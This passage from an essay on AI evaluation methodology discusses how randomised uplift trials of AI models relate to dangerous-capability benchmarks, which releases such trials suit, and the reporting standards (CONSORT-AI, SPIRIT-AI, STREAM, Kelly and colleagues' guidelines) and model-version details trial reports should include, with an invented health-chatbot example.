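It is less clear that the trials could validate the benchmarks. In both the Oxford study and Active Site's trial, models that scored well on benchmarks gave users no clear benefit. That is a reason to run trials, but it also suggests that benchmark scores can't simply replace trials in the months between them.

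Researchers would need results for many models to translate a benchmark score into an expected benefit. Two trials a year, each testing two models in separate arms, would give only eight results after two years. Users would have become more skilled by then, so the same score might no longer correspond to the same benefit. It seems more realistic to use the trials to check whether models reach a benchmark's warning threshold well before they give novices much practical help.

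The evidence would also be old by the time anyone used it. If results took six months to appear, as Active Site's did, the latest results would always be between six and twelve months old. Three or four different models might successively top Epoch AI's index between one trial and the next.

For this reason, the post limits the proposal to releases that developers can largely reverse. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The proposal doesn't cover models whose weights anyone can download, cases where even a few months of risk would be unacceptable, or very long gaps between trials.

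This condition is reasonable, but "reversible" needs a narrow reading. A developer can stop a model from giving dangerous advice, but can't take back advice it has already given. Safeguards also take time to build, so the post recommends developing them before a trial shows they are needed. The filters that block dangerous biology answers, for example, probably took teams of engineers months.

### Standards for reporting trials

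Medicine's standards for describing a trial are easier to adopt than its timetable. CONSORT is a widely used checklist of what to report about a finished randomised trial. SPIRIT is the equivalent for the protocol, which researchers write before the trial starts. Both have had versions for medical AI since 2020. According to Kelly and colleagues, CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, including the algorithm's version, and researchers following SPIRIT-AI should plan how they will handle updates.

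The argument for adopting these standards is that medical researchers have spent decades learning what gets left out of trial reports. A team that has to account for every participant can't drop 25 people who did badly without reporting it. Shared headings also make it easier to combine trials, which matters more when each trial tests a different model and few are large. Hong and colleagues say their trial meets the 2025 edition of CONSORT, so the checklist can be used outside medicine.

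However, a checklist can't make a badly designed trial good. A trial that compares ten participants with last year's control arm is still badly designed, even if the researchers report both facts clearly.

Kelly and colleagues also object that the AI versions assume a medical setting and a product that doesn't change. The second objection seems too strong, because they describe SPIRIT-AI as covering updates. They are more convincing when they say that existing standards neglect AI use by people in the control arm and how participants changed or accepted a model's output.

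Their own framework has 33 guidelines, which cover design and analysis as well as reporting. Under these guidelines, researchers should, for example, state in advance how they expect the model to help and how it might fail, collect information about harms in both arms, and offer the control arm access to the AI after the study. Kelly and colleagues admit that small teams may find this too expensive. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better studies.

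None of the 33 guidelines is specifically about model versions. Kelly and colleagues recommend fixing the version when discussing internal validity, and they mention changes to the AI in their guideline on sensitivity checks. A team that used only the guideline titles as a checklist could miss the subject. One guideline does ask researchers to attach a completed CONSORT-AI or SPIRIT-AI checklist, which would help fill the gap.

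McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM as a standard for tests of dangerous capabilities. According to Kelly and colleagues, it concentrates on benchmarks and excludes randomised uplift trials. A developer that publishes both benchmark results and uplift trials for one model therefore needs two standards.

Kelly and colleagues also argue that the strength of a claim should depend on how well others can check it. Their four levels, from lowest to highest, are disclosing what was done, sharing the data and materials, having an independent party verify them, and repeating the analysis or the study. Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the study with new participants and the same version. Other researchers can still reanalyse the original data, so complete logs are more important in this field than in most.

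### What to report about the model version

A reader needs enough detail to tell which system produced the result and whether it resembles the one in use today. The report should state:

- the exact model identifier for every version, not just a product name such as "ChatGPT"
- the settings, the system prompt, and any memory, web search or other tools
- which safety filters were on
- the dates on which each version was available, and to which participants
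- how much participants used each version, if they had a choice
- what AI the control arm could use, including AI answers in search results
- how the researchers checked for silent changes, and what they found
- whether other researchers can still get access to the version

Trial reports should give calendar dates. Hong and colleagues write that GPT-5 joined their trial on August 7, but they call that day 28 in one place and put it in week 5 in another, although it was in week 7. Readers can resolve the inconsistency only because the paper gives the calendar date.

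For an invented trial of a health chatbot, the statement might read:

> All 400 people in the chatbot arm used version X (saved on 10 February) through our website between 2 and 27 March. Web search and memory were off, and the developer's standard safety filter was on. The appendix contains the system prompt and settings. We sent the chatbot the same 50 prompts every morning. On 18 March, after 290 people had finished, refusals rose from 4 to 13 and stayed there. The developer has not told us why. The chatbot's effect was 9 percentage points before that date and 3 points after it. People in the control arm could use any search engine, including its AI answers. The developer will withdraw version X in September.

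The drop from 9 points to 3 could easily be due to chance, because only 110 people were left in the chatbot arm after 18 March. But a reader who knows about the refusals can at least see that "version X" may have been two different systems.
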